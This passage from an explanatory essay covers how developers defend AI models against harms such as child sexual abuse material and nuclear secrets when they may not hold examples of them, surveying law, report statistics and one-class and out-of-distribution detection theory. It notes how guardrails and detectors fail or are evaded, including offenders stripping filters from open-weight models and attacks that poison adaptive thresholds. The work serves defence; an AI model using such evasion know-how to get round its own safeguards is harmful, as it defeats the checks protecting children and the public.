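# Defending AI models against harms whose examples may not be collected

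## Harms that developers may not collect examples of

Prohibited examples are examples of a harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer may not collect, make or keep because of law, ethics or secrecy. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most countries make it a crime to possess CSAM, with no general exemption for a company that wants to stop its image generator from producing it. Governments also classify much of what they know about nuclear weapons, so private developers cannot access it. Some biological knowledge is a similar case. Much of it is legal to read, but an organized collection of the most dangerous parts would itself be a hazard.

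*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, calls the restrictions on CSAM ethical and necessary. But the restrictions also create a practical problem, because the ordinary methods of making a model safe require harmful examples.

### What developers use harmful examples for

An AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on new data, which developers use to teach a model to decline certain requests. The distribution of the data is the pattern of which cases appear and how often. Models and detectors generally perform well on new cases from the distribution they were trained on, and less predictably on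 others. Developers would therefore like to have in-distribution harmful examples, which are true instances of the harm drawn from the cases the defence will handle in use. A real offender's request is such an example, but a researcher's guess at what an offender would write may not be.

Harmful examples have three uses in defending a model. Developers train on them, either by showing a detector harmful and harmless items until it can separate the two, or by showing a chat model harmful requests paired with refusals. They also hold some examples back to test the defences and count the failures. Finally, when an attacker gets past the defences, somebody has to compare what the attacker obtained with real harmful material to judge how serious the failure was, because a chatbot that answers a forbidden question confidently but wrongly has failed less badly than one that answers it correctly.

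A detector has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Changing the flagging threshold lowers one and raises the other. Developers can measure the false positive rate with benign data alone, but they need harmful inputs to measure the miss rate.

When harmful inputs are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose a detector screens a million images, ten of them harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%. It catches nine of the ten but also flags about 1,000 harmless images, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Amazon accepted a similar tradeoff in 2025, when it scanned the training data for its AI models against a database of hashes (digital fingerprints) of known CSAM. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC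 about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Amazon deliberately chose an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

### What each prohibition takes away

Malware is a useful baseline because the law allows developers to write it and train on it. The leading laboratories actively do both, according to Kale and colleagues.

For CSAM the law removes nearly everything. Kale and colleagues sum up the position, mainly from a US standpoint, in a table of who may do what:

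| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The hotlines include the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, which receive reports from the public and from companies. Developers have only limited exceptions. In certain cases, a company may extract embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an image) from CSAM it has detected on its own platform and train a detector on them. To access the material directly, it needs to partner with a hotline or the police.

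The restriction in the bottom row hinders testing the most. A hotline is allowed to train a detector, but not to test directly whether an image generator can produce CSAM, because that means producing some. The police are allowed to do both, but Kale and colleagues point out that they may have neither the budget nor the technical staff. The phrase "illegal to generate" slightly simplifies American law. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes constitutional limits on prosecutions over computer-generated images. But *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that no federal protection covered companies that test their models for CSAM, and few companies will want to risk prosecution to find out where those limits are.

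Nuclear weapons knowledge is secret rather than contraband. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry uses the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. According to the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data*, some interpreters take this to mean that such information is "born classified", even when no government agency created it. On that reading, a correct design detail that a model worked out itself would also be classified.

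A developer without security clearance can still write worrying questions and put them to its model, but it cannot train on the true answers or tell whether the model's answers are true. The lack of clearance therefore most limits its ability to judge what an attacker obtained. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made a similar point in a press release quoted in the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), saying that the sensitivity of the information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

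Developers hold back from collecting examples of dangerous biology largely out of prudence. Much of the science is in journals and textbooks, so a developer can lawfully train and test on a good deal of it. But someone who gathered the scattered pieces into one set and labelled the right and wrong answers would have done part of an attacker's work, and nobody could recall the set once it leaked. Developers can use the less hazardous parts for training and routine tests. Grading a successful attack requires the most sensitive material, because the grader needs a correct answer to compare against.

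Other restricted data is easier for developers to work with than any of these. Kale and colleagues mention medical records, which US privacy law also protects. Developers' access to the records is limited, but no comparable rule stops them from generating similar text or evaluating a model that handles it.

### Four constraints, and the case for doing the old things properly

Kale and colleagues' main claim is that existing AI safety research makes assumptions that the law and ethics of child protection do not allow. They name four constraints. The first is data, because developers cannot hold CSAM and privacy statutes also restrict data about children in general. The second is evaluation, because developers usually assess a model by prompting it and examining the output, and no standard CSAM test set can exist. The third is the adversarial setting, in which offenders work together to get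 round safeguards, developers publish only high-level descriptions of their defences, and the harm is grave enough to demand strict guarantees. The fourth is wellbeing, because the material can traumatise the people who review it.

They then list 15 open problems and mark which constraints affect each. The adversarial setting affects 14 of them, evaluation ten, data nine and wellbeing seven. By their tally, much of the difficulty would therefore remain even if developers could lawfully hold every example they wanted.

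That gives some support to a rival view, which Kale and colleagues also report, that child safety needs no new methods, only stronger and more consistent use of existing ones. Filtering of training data, adversarial testing and monitoring after release are the same tools that developers use against disinformation or extremist content, and developers have applied them to child safety inconsistently. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) notes that developers do not universally filter CSAM out of training data, and that early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on a collection that included some illegal material. Kale and colleagues read the public documentation for 14 image and video generators and found that five had no model card (the standard disclosure document) and that only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on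 CSAM. They acknowledge that a safeguard may exist even if the documentation does not mention it, but closing these gaps would not have required new methods.

They answer that the legal restrictions make even familiar methods harder to use and sometimes require entirely new ones. This answer is most convincing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models that offenders have adapted to produce it, derive from open-source models. A user who has downloaded a model can remove its content filter with small changes to the code, so better filtering by the original developer achieves little. Cleaner training data still affects a downloaded model, but it may not be enough, because a model can combine lawful concepts it learned separately into something its training data never contained, as Kale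 and colleagues showed with blonde hair and eyeglasses. Better practice would probably prevent a good share of the harm, particularly on services that companies host themselves, but it would not give developers a lawful way to check that a model had become safe.

Kale and colleagues also mention people who would put the effort into education, victim support and criminal law instead of technical safeguards. They reply that policy must be paired with technical work.

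### How much AI-generated material there is

The figures on scale should be treated with caution, especially the one for 2025. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports to NCMEC of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, against 7,000 in 2023–2024. The 7,000 does not match NCMEC's own counts of 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024. For the first half of 2025, Pfefferkorn puts the total at 485,000, of which 380,000 came from Amazon's scans of its training data. Amazon says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, which would mean that at least 78% of the total did not.

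For the whole of 2025, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon. A breakdown of the rest appears in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026):

- more than 145,000 reports of users altering CSAM files with AI tools;
- more than 30,000 of users attempting to generate CSAM from uploaded images and text prompts;
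- over 7,000 of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM;
- more than 12,000 of CSAM in AI training data;
- 3,000 of other abuse, such as grooming by chat;
- more than 133,000 with too little information to tell how anyone had used AI.

The 2025 figure for offenders' use of generative AI is therefore between 7,000 and 182,000 reports, depending on what is counted. The higher number is the sum of the first three lines. These are counts of reports, not of individual images or videos. Since 2023, NCMEC has classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM and identified more than 275 victims.

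The IWF's numbers are smaller and cleaner because its analysts assess each item against the legal definition. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Video grew faster, from 13 AI videos in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*. The IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) puts the combined total of images and videos at 8,029 in 2025, up 14% on the year before. The 400% rise that Kale and colleagues quote from the IWF refers to webpages, which rose from 42 in the first half of 2024 to 210 a year later, according to The Japan Times. These counts show a clear increase, but the true total is unknown because they include only what analysts found, which depends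 on where they looked.

Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, said in response to the 2026 figures that technology companies must build tools that nobody can abuse in this way (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). A developer would have trouble showing that its tools met that standard.

### Prohibited harms compared with rare and unforeseen ones

CSAM exists in large quantities, but developers lack permission to use it. NCMEC had labelled 77.1 million files by the end of 2025 and shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. This restriction separates prohibited harms from rare ones. A developer worried about a rare harm has few examples, but it may keep each one it finds, make artificial copies and variations, and test against all of them.

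A harm that nobody has foreseen poses a different problem, because it has no examples and nobody can describe it or pick a sensible stand-in for it. A prohibited harm usually has a definition in a statute or classification guide, and some police officers, hotline analysts or weapons scientists know it well. Their knowledge can reach a developer in other forms even when the examples cannot. The distinction is less clear in practice, because offenders keep inventing new ways to ask for the same forbidden thing. Even a developer with a clear definition of the harm will meet kinds of requests it did not expect.

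### Three defences and four substitutes

A developer has three main defences. Detection uses a separate program, often called a guardrail, to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Refusal is the model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Tamper-resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards, or add a harmful capability, by changing its weights. It matters most for open-weight models, because offenders fine-tune downloaded models on their own machines, where the developer cannot enforce a guardrail.

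All three defences normally depend on harmful examples. Kale and colleagues write that accurate CSAM classifiers require offender data. Refusal training requires prompts similar to those the model should refuse, and methods that protect a model against harmful fine-tuning often have to train on the task they are meant to block. Examples are perhaps easiest to obtain for refusal training, because companies see offenders' prompts on their own services. Kale and colleagues urge companies to share these prompts with one another through trusted organisations. Prompts invented by a company's own testers are less useful because they may not resemble what offenders type.

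Researchers have tried four substitutes for the missing examples. The first is to have an organisation that lawfully holds the material train or check the defence, so that the developer never holds it. US government nuclear experts did this for an Anthropic classifier. The second is to write a specification of what is forbidden and what is allowed, which a model can learn to apply. This relies on the model understanding the words well enough to recognise things it has never seen.

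A third is a proxy concept, a lawful concept that stands in for the prohibited one in training or tests. Industry already relies on proxies for red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The Technology Coalition, an industry group, recommends lawful stand-ins where direct testing is impossible in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), and concedes that the legal constraints limit what testing can reveal. A good result on the proxy is evidence about the real harm only to the extent that the two are alike, and the developer may have no lawful way to measure that.

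The remaining substitute is benign data, which contains no examples of the harm and which a developer may lawfully hold in any quantity. A detector trained only on benign data can learn what ordinary inputs look like and flag inputs that differ. This approach assumes that harmful inputs differ from ordinary ones in ways the detector can pick up.

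## One-class and open-set methods: learning only from what is allowed

Engineers were fitting detectors to normal data alone long before chatbot safety was a concern. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, mention jet engine vibrations, medical abnormalities and network intrusions as applications. An engine maker has many hours of recordings from healthy engines and very few from engines about to fail, so it models the healthy ones and investigates whatever does not fit. A developer with plenty of benign data and no lawful access to harmful data is in a similar position. Unlike the engine maker, though, the developer faces offenders who often try to make their requests look ordinary.

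### One-class, open-set and out-of-distribution detection

A one-class classifier is trained only on benign data and flags whatever lies outside it. Open-set recognition starts from several labelled categories instead. A photo sorter trained on cats, dogs and horses must label a new dog correctly and reject an aeroplane as none of the three. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection determines whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

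Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, treat all of these as one formal problem. The training data come from a distribution B with K labelled categories. The inputs that arrive in use come from a mixture,

(1 − π) · B + π · H,

where H is the distribution of everything foreign and π is its share, which nobody knows in advance. The classifier must give inputs from B their correct label and put inputs from H into one extra category. With K = 1 this is one-class classification, and with K greater than 1 it is open-set recognition. A company with an unsorted pile of lawful images faces the one-class problem. If somebody sorts the pile by subject, the open-set methods become available too.

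An input can be unlike most of the training data without being harmful. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift, which changes how an input looks but not what it is (a blurred photograph of a cat), from semantic shift, which introduces a new category. They also point out that an outlier may be a rare member of the training distribution. A developer wants to flag one particular semantic shift and leave blurred photographs, odd hobbies and rare languages alone, but nothing in the benign data distinguishes that shift from the rest.

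### Drawing a boundary around benign data

The best-known one-class method is the one-class support vector machine. Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a function that is positive on a region holding most of the data and negative everywhere else. Their method maps each training point xᵢ to a point Φ(xᵢ) in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one among the original inputs. It then finds the flat boundary that separates the mapped points from the origin by the widest margin. For n training points the problem is to

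minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here w sets the direction of the boundary, and ρ/‖w‖ is its distance from the origin. The slack ξᵢ is zero for a training point on the accepted side and increases with the point's distance from the boundary on the other side. The detector flags a new input x when w · Φ(x) is less than ρ. With the usual choice of Φ, w · Φ(x) is near zero for an input unlike anything in the training data, so the origin stands in for the missing harmful examples.

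The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets how strictly the boundary must enclose the training data. It is an upper limit on the share of points that fall outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors, the points that determine where the boundary runs. With 10,000 benign images and ν = 0.05, at most 500 images fall outside and at least 500 are support vectors. Under mild conditions, both shares approach ν as the dataset grows, so a developer can treat ν as a target false positive rate.

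David Tax and Robert Duin's support vector data description (2004) draws a sphere instead of a plane. It looks for the centre a and radius R that

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

A larger C penalizes training points outside the sphere more heavily, so the sphere grows to include more of them. With C = 1/(νn) and the most common kernel (the function that measures similarity between two inputs), the sphere and the plane give the same detector.

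Neither objective contains a term for missed harm, which makes it hard to choose the kernel's width. If the width is too narrow, the boundary shrinks to small regions around individual training points and the detector flags most new benign inputs. If it is too wide, the boundary is loose enough to include harmful inputs. Developers would normally choose the width by testing on known harmful examples. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison by Škvára and colleagues in which two kinds of neural network beat a simple nearest-neighbour detector only when the researchers could tune them on known outliers.

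### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose a detector reduces every input to a single number, and that for benign inputs this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer with enough benign data can estimate that curve closely. To get a false positive rate of 5% without any idea of where the harm lies, the developer flags the least dense 5% of the curve, which is everything below −1.96 or above 1.96. For a false positive rate of 0.1% the cutoffs move out to −3.29 and 3.29. The miss rate then depends entirely on a distribution the developer has never seen:

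| Harmful inputs | Miss rate at 5% false positives | Miss rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Far away: mean 6, standard deviation 1 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| Overlapping: mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 48% | 90% |
| Inside the benign range: mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 99.99% | Almost 100% |

A benign test set would give the same false positive rate in all three rows.

The misses in the overlapping case can be roughly divided by cause. If the developer knew that harmful inputs lie on the high side, it could flag only inputs above 1.64, which would cut the miss rate from 48% to 36% while keeping the false positive rate at 5%. No detector can do better than 36% at that false positive rate, even one trained on harmful examples, because the two curves overlap. The other 12 percentage points come from not knowing which side the harmful inputs are on.

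### The hidden background distribution

Steinwart and colleagues proved that flagging low-density inputs amounts to classifying benign data against an assumed background distribution, which they call μ. The policy is therefore not neutral, even though it uses only benign data.

The argument is short. Let h(x) be the density of benign data relative to μ, meaning how many times more common x is among benign inputs than in the background. The detector flags x when h(x) is at or below some cutoff c. Now imagine a game in which somebody draws a benign input with probability s = 1/(1 + c), and otherwise draws one from μ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given x is benign is

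s · h(x) / (s · h(x) + 1 − s),

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) is greater than c. So the low-density detector is the best possible player of this imaginary game.

In the worked example, suppose the background is spread evenly from −10 to 10, so its density is 0.05. The benign density at the cutoff of 1.96 is about 0.058, so c is about 1.17 and s is about 0.46. A developer who considered only benign data has therefore built the detector that would be ideal if 54% of inputs were harmful and those harmful inputs were spread evenly from −10 to 10, which nobody believes about any real harm.

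Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly treat μ as uniform. But uniformity depends on the features, the measurements the detector receives. A distribution that is even over word frequencies is very uneven over topics, and vice versa. A text detector whose features mostly capture rare vocabulary will flag medical jargon and pass a dangerous question asked in plain words. By choosing the features, the developer guesses how the harm differs from ordinary text, intentionally or not.

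Steinwart and colleagues put this equivalence to use by drawing artificial points from the background distribution μ, labeling them as anomalies and training an ordinary support vector machine to separate them from the real data. They also show how to estimate the resulting error rate from a benign test set and knowledge of μ, so developers can compare detectors without any harmful examples. However, the ranking depends on the choice of μ. A detector that is excellent at separating benign images from random noise may be poor at separating them from harmful images.

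### Why foreign data can look more likely than the training data

Neural networks can now estimate densities for inputs as complicated as photographs, but the choice of background may still matter even with a good density model. The main evidence comes from experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

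A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored unseen CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.46 bits per dimension and images of house numbers at 2.39, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. This makes a typical house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that flagged low likelihood would therefore have flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs and passed the house numbers.

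Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of model and several other pairs of datasets. Neither averaging five separately trained copies of Glow nor stopping training early removed it. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, a 2021 paper, says the failure is especially likely when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data.

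Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the averages and spread of pixel values in the two collections. The averages are roughly the same, but the house numbers vary less around them. Their variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. A density model peaks near the middle of its training data, so a collection that clusters more tightly around the middle gets a higher likelihood. For a restricted version of Glow, they showed with an approximate calculation that this would happen whatever values the model's parameters took. They also confirmed the theory's prediction that greying an image (moving its pixels towards the middle value) raises its likelihood. The harmful inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in the worked example are a simple case of the same effect.

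One fix is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. In many dimensions, the region of highest density may contain almost no data. If an input has 3,072 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density is greatest at the centre, yet nearly all inputs lie in a thin shell about 55 units away, give or take a unit or two. This shell is close to what information theorists call the typical set. A typicality test accepts a batch of inputs if its average log-density is within a small margin of the average for the whole distribution. Inputs with standard deviation 0.5 would lie about 28 units from the centre, where a detector that flags only low density would accept them but a typicality test would reject them. Trust The Typical, a guardrail for language models, applies a related idea to benign text.

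Better density models do not reliably make better detectors either. Li and colleagues consider the overlapping pair from the worked example, a benign curve centred on 0 and a foreign one centred on 2, and fit the benign data with a normal curve whose centre they can move. A centre at 0 describes the benign data perfectly, but detection keeps improving however far left the centre moves, because the model then treats only high values as improbable. When they deliberately degraded the fit of a density model of real image features, it likewise became steadily better at detecting foreign images.

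### What a perfect density model would leave unsolved

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a density-based detector can fail even if the developer has the exact density of the benign data, with no estimation error.

They start from the idea that an input is only one way of representing a thing. The same photograph can be a grid of pixel values or a compressed file, and if a program can convert each into the other without loss, both contain the same information. Whether the photograph is anomalous should therefore not depend on the format, but its density does. If an invertible function f rewrites x as f(x), the density at f(x) is the density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches the space around x, so stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

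Le Lan and Dinh conclude from this that almost any continuous distribution can be rewritten so that every input has exactly the same density, which makes density scoring and typicality tests useless. Another rewriting can give every input any chosen density, even completely reversing the original ranking. In two or more dimensions, it is also possible to swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting all data into a standard form with a known distribution before looking for anomalies therefore doesn't solve the problem.

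In one of their examples, which needs no exotic rewriting, they generated 15,625 pixels, almost all in various shades of black, with about one in a thousand white. A person would easily pick out the white pixels as the unusual ones. But the whites are all nearly identical, while the blacks cover a range of colours a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density. Density scoring flagged a particular dark grey instead of the white pixels.

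Le Lan and Dinh accept that features are rarely designed to fool a detector, but they note that cameras, compression and resizing all transform images in ways that no one chose with anomaly detection in mind. Their formal results cover continuous inputs and so exclude text, although they expect similar trouble from the arbitrary ways of cutting text into units. Density methods can still succeed, but I think much of their success then depends on the features.

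They regard density ratios as more promising. A ratio detector compares an input's density under the benign distribution with its density under an explicit background distribution, and the result does not change when the data are re-encoded invertibly. But the developer must then state a guess about how anomalies are distributed, which makes explicit the assumption contained in Steinwart and colleagues' background μ.

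### Open-set classifiers

Labelled categories give a detector more to work with, but an ordinary classifier has a flaw of its own. A linear classifier that separates cats from dogs divides the whole space in two, so it assigns a label to inputs arbitrarily far from any cat or dog it has seen. Walter Scheirer and colleagues (2013) proposed a measure of this overreach, called open-space risk. For a category with recognition function f, which is 1 where the classifier accepts an input and 0 elsewhere, it is

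R(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over the open space ÷ ∫ f(x) dx over the whole space,

where the open space is the part far from all training data and the whole space is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training data. The measure is therefore the share of the accepted region that has no evidence behind it. Training minimises this risk plus a weighted term for ordinary errors on the training data. The integral counts every part of the space equally, so it too assumes a uniform background.

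OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, adapts the idea to neural networks. A classifier network produces a raw score for each category, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training examples in each category, then fits a Weibull curve (a standard model of extreme values) to the largest distances from that average. When the curve shows that a new input is unusually far from a category's average, OpenMax moves part of that category's logit to a new "unknown" category. For example, an input might have logits of 5 for dog and 1 for cat, but lie so far from the dog average that the dog logit keeps only a fifth of its value. The logits become 1 for dog, 1 for cat and 4 for unknown, and softmax gives unknown a probability of about 91%.

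Simpler detectors use the logits directly. The softmax score is the highest probability that the network gives to any category, and the detector flags an input when that score is low. The energy score, in the form that Fang and colleagues use, is

E = T · log Σ exp(f_c / T),

where f_c is the logit for category c and T is a constant called the temperature. A low E is suspicious. The two scores can disagree, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 5 and 0. With T = 1, the energy scores are about 10 and 5.

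Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure the wrong thing. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate them, so it may be confident about an aeroplane that happens to have some of those features. It can also have low confidence in an ordinary photograph that shows two objects. They tested 14 image classifiers at a threshold that accepts 95% of benign images, which is the 5% false positive rate of the worked example. With softmax, energy and similar scores, the average miss rate was over 60%. The results were worse on text, where a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed more than 92% of the examples from two other language datasets.

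Detectors that measure distance between features have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could flag dogs as foreign. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random foreign input as more suspicious than a random benign one. The training task did not require features that separate cats from dogs, so the network had not learned them.

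Larger models improve detection, but slowly. To find the limit for any detector using a given model's features, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both benign and foreign images. Even with a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier scored below 0.95 AUROC on their hardest test, and detectors without access to foreign images did worse. Much of that gap came from irrelevant features. Restricting the distance measure to the most useful features raised its AUROC by over ten percentage points on average. However, the features that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who may not look at examples of the harm has no obvious way to choose them.

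### Training on stand-in outliers

Outlier exposure tries to supply some of the missing information. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the detector on benign data together with an auxiliary set of outliers. For a classifier, the training objective is

average loss on benign examples + λ · average loss on outliers,

where the outlier term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the categories. The weight λ sets how much the outliers matter. The network thus learns to be confident about benign inputs and unsure about the stand-ins, in the hope that it will also be unsure about anomalies it has never met. Hendrycks and colleagues found significantly better detection of unseen anomalies in both images and text, and used the method to reduce the problem with house numbers.

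For a prohibited harm, the stand-ins must be lawful, so the method becomes training on proxy concepts. Li and colleagues confirmed that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks with new categories, but it did not help with handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted or restyled versions of the familiar categories.

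They also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a separate "other" category made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which more closely resemble the benign categories. This is a concern here because the harmful inputs that matter most may be the ones closest to lawful material.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) is more favourable to training an ordinary classifier to separate normal images from auxiliary ones, and challenges the belief that image anomaly detection needs specialised unsupervised methods. But it also reports that this approach, called outlier exposure, struggles when the normal data are highly diverse or the anomalies very subtle. On a benchmark of manufacturing defects, random natural images were uninformative as outliers. A general-purpose chatbot presents both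 difficulties, because its benign traffic is extremely diverse and a carefully worded harmful request is a subtle anomaly.

### When detection is learnable

A better method might avoid these experimental failures. Fang and colleagues examined what any method could achieve. They call OOD detection learnable if some training procedure, given only benign data, comes arbitrarily close to the best detector it could choose as the data grow. The procedure chooses from a fixed set of detectors, such as all neural networks of a certain size, and it must succeed for every combination of benign and foreign distributions under consideration.

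Without restrictions on the distributions, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice. In the worked example, harmful inputs could centre on either 2 or −2. The benign data are the same in both cases, so any training procedure produces the same detector, but the best detector flags high values in the first case and low values in the second. Collecting more benign data cannot help, because the two cases differ only in their harmful inputs.

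The proof by Fang and colleagues relies on a different unknown, the share α of harmful inputs. A detector's overall error is (1 − α) times its error on benign inputs plus α times its error on harmful ones. Their "linear condition" requires that a single detector be able to do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once, so that the lowest achievable overall error equals the same weighted sum of the two lowest separate errors. This condition fails when the distributions of benign and harmful inputs overlap. Flagging nothing gives no errors on benign inputs and flagging everything gives no errors on harmful ones, so the weighted sum is zero. But for curves centred on 0 and 2 in equal proportions, even the best detector is wrong 16% of the time. The best compromise between the two kinds of error depends on α, which cannot be estimated from benign data alone.

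The problem can remain even without the overlap. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for families of detectors that have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many different inputs, provided that for every input, some detector in the family would flag it. Roughly, the benign region can have any shape and harmful inputs can sit in its smallest gaps, but a detector of limited complexity cannot follow every detail of its boundary.

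They also identify conditions under which detection is learnable:

- There is a minimum distance between benign and foreign inputs, and the family of detectors is suitable. In a bounded space, even a simple nearest-neighbour detector then succeeds with enough data.
- The number of possible inputs is finite, benign and foreign inputs do not overlap, and the family is rich enough to draw almost any boundary.
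- The number of possible benign distributions is finite, and for each of them one detector is nearly optimal against all the foreign distributions that could accompany it. In a bounded space, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.
- The densities stay within fixed limits, and the family has limited complexity but always contains a detector that makes no errors.

Some of these are less useful in practice than they sound. The number of digital images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. A detector could satisfy the theory by memorising the benign images it is trained on and flagging everything else, but with any practical amount of training data it would flag nearly every new photograph.

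The distance condition matters most for prohibited harms. An image either meets the legal definition of CSAM or does not, so in principle lawful and unlawful images need not overlap, but they will overlap in a detector's features if those features discard the relevant details. Benign and harmful text can overlap exactly. A student and an attacker may send the same question about reactor physics, and no detector that sees only the question can tell them apart. For both images and text, measuring the distance between the benign and harmful distributions would require harmful examples.

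Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, later proved similar impossibility results for the AUROC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold or on how common the harm is, and concluded that nobody should expect a universal detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detection works reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory. They show that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from case to case. This helps, but a developer that cannot examine the harm may be unable to tell which case it is in, and so whether it has collected enough data.

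*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) contains another impossibility theorem, for detectors that reset their threshold using unlabelled traffic. Operators might want this because benign traffic changes over time. If the number of suspicious inputs rises, however, the cause may be an attack or a harmless change in what users do, and the theorem constructs two worlds in which the scores look identical. A threshold that keeps the false positive rate at α in the harmless world can guarantee to catch only a share

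κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the harmful inputs in the other, where π is their share of the traffic. With α at 5% and π at 10%, κ is about 34%. The original threshold would have caught all of them.

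## Language-model guardrails trained on benign text

Two recent systems guard chatbots without training on any harmful text. Trust The Typical (T3) flags unusual-looking prompts to general-purpose chatbots. Domain certification limits the probability that a single-purpose chatbot produces any particular off-topic answer.

### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, argue that developers should model safe use instead of cataloguing attacks. They reason that adversarial prompts must fall outside the typical set of ordinary prompts to get past a model's defences. This is plausible for jailbreaks, which often rely on strange wording, but less so for plain requests for something forbidden.

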